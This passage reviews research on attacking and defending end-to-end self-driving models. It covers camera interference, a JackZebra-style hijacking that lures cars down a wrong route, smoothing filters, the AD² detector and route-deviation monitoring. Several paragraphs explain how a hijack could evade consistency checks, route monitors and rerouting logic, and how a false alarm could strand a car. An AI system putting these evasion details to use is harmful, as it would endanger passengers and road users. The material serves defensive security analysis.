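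A stopped car has lost its route integrity as completely as a hijacked one, but it may commit no infractions. In tests by Sahu and colleagues, Transfuser covered 0.26% of its route, or about 3 metres, with the strongest electromagnetic interference in every frame, and it committed no infractions.

### Smoothing and attack detection

The smoothing defence that Sun and colleagues tested on TCP blurs the parts of an image with the sharpest changes in colour or brightness, adding about 11 milliseconds of processing per frame. The drop from 13 to 9 successful hijackings on 14 routes overstates the protection. One of the five failures also occurred without the defence. In the other four, the car had already gone the wrong way at the junction and covered 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting away. This means 13 of the 14 cars left their own route with or without smoothing. Because those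 four cars still followed the attacker through the junction, the drop is also weaker evidence that the patterns, rather than the lead car itself, drew the victims through it.

Similar filters had done little to stop Sato and colleagues' dirty-road attack. A detector could instead raise an alarm when the camera images look abnormal. Sahu and colleagues built one, AD², which compares the overlapping views of three cameras with one another and with the previous set of images. It correctly sorted all 4,450 test samples into normal images and the three types of attack, while CyberDet, an earlier detector, was 98.1% accurate. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample, fast enough for a moving car.

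The attacks were tested in a closed loop, but Sahu and colleagues scored the detector only on recorded images, and a safe stop after an alarm is only a proposal. The detector had also been trained on the same three attacks, although on a different route. Two other methods, which check for departures from normal images, were only about 40% accurate. AD² might therefore miss a new type of attack, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

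The results may not carry over to printed or displayed patches. Interference inside a camera can make its image disagree with those from neighbouring cameras or with its own previous frame. A screen on a lead car is a real object, so every camera facing it records the same pattern, and it moves from frame to frame as any other car would. A consistency check would therefore have fewer inconsistencies to detect, although a detector could still learn to recognise such patterns by their appearance.

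Comparing a longer series of frames has the same limit. It can expose an object that appears for a moment, and a tracker ignores many brief detection errors. In a hijacking, however, the lead car stays in view and the victim's path may change smoothly, so each step from one frame to the next can look normal even when the car is following the wrong road.

### Other sensors and emergency brakes

A second type of sensor is most useful when an attack gives the car false information about an obstacle, although Cao and colleagues' cone went undetected by both camera and lidar. During a hijacking, the lidar could correctly measure a car ahead and the open road beyond it, but those measurements would not show that the passenger had asked to go another way.

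Correct data from another sensor does not guarantee a correct decision. Transfuser combines camera images and lidar data in one network. Sahu and colleagues disturbed only the cameras, but the intact lidar data did not prevent the 11 collisions. Interfuser generally did better, which they credit to a separate safety controller that limits the model's actions. In the run without an attack, the controller's caution contributed to Interfuser's failure to finish the route in time.

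Emergency braking activates later still, when a collision is close. It could limit the harm from a hidden obstacle or a lane departure, although it never engaged in the Toyota Camry that Sato and colleagues tested. A hijacked car that keeps a safe distance from the lead car does not trigger emergency braking.

### Would ordinary route monitoring expose a hijack?

The simplest check is to compare the car's position with its planned route. JackZebra does not alter the GPS signal, so the car has the information it needs to make this comparison. CARLA already applies a basic version of this check with its 30-metre limit on deviation from the route.

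Suppose the planned route turns left at a right-angled junction and the hijacked car goes straight on at 30 km/h. It moves 8.3 metres further from the planned route every second and crosses the 30-metre limit after 3.6 seconds. At that speed, an average three-junction hijacking would last about 21 seconds, so an alarm at the first junction could come well before the hijacking ended.

An attacker who does not know the planned route would also find it hard to avoid such an alarm on purpose, because they could not look for a diversion that stays close to that route. A robotaxi company could run the check remotely, without relying on the passenger to recognise the streets.

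This check is slow to detect that the car has taken the wrong road when that road leaves the planned one at a small angle. If the two roads separate at 15 degrees, the car must travel 30 / sin 15° ≈ 116 metres before it is 30 metres off its route, which takes about 14 seconds at 30 km/h. A tighter limit would give an earlier warning but cause more false alarms when the GPS position is inaccurate.

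Normal rerouting can also hide the evidence of an attack. When a car misses a turn, the software usually calculates a new route from its current position, and the measured deviation returns to zero. A monitor that checks only the latest route could therefore miss a series of wrong turns. To detect them, it would need to store the original route, count the recalculations or check whether the remaining distance keeps growing. Roadworks can produce the same signs, so the monitor would also have to distinguish a long detour from an attack.

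An attacker might also spoof GPS so that the reported position appears to follow the planned route. Narain and colleagues showed that inertial sensors would not always expose this. Sun and colleagues did not test this combination.

The JackZebra paper proposes defences that compare camera images with maps, satellite positions and inertial measurements over a longer drive, but it does not test any of them. The nearest tested example is TCP's GPS-based steering rule, though it is unclear how much it helps against JackZebra.

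Even a timely alarm doesn't determine what the car should do next. If the car plans another route but uses the same driving model, the lead car can continue the attack. If it stops, an attacker who can trigger the alarm can strand it, much as roadside boxes did in tests by Wan and colleagues. A remote operator could decide whether to stop or continue, but may not resolve the problem quickly. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones, without any known attack. It called remote operators twice, but their help made matters worse. A road crew had to come, and the trip was delayed by more than ten minutes.
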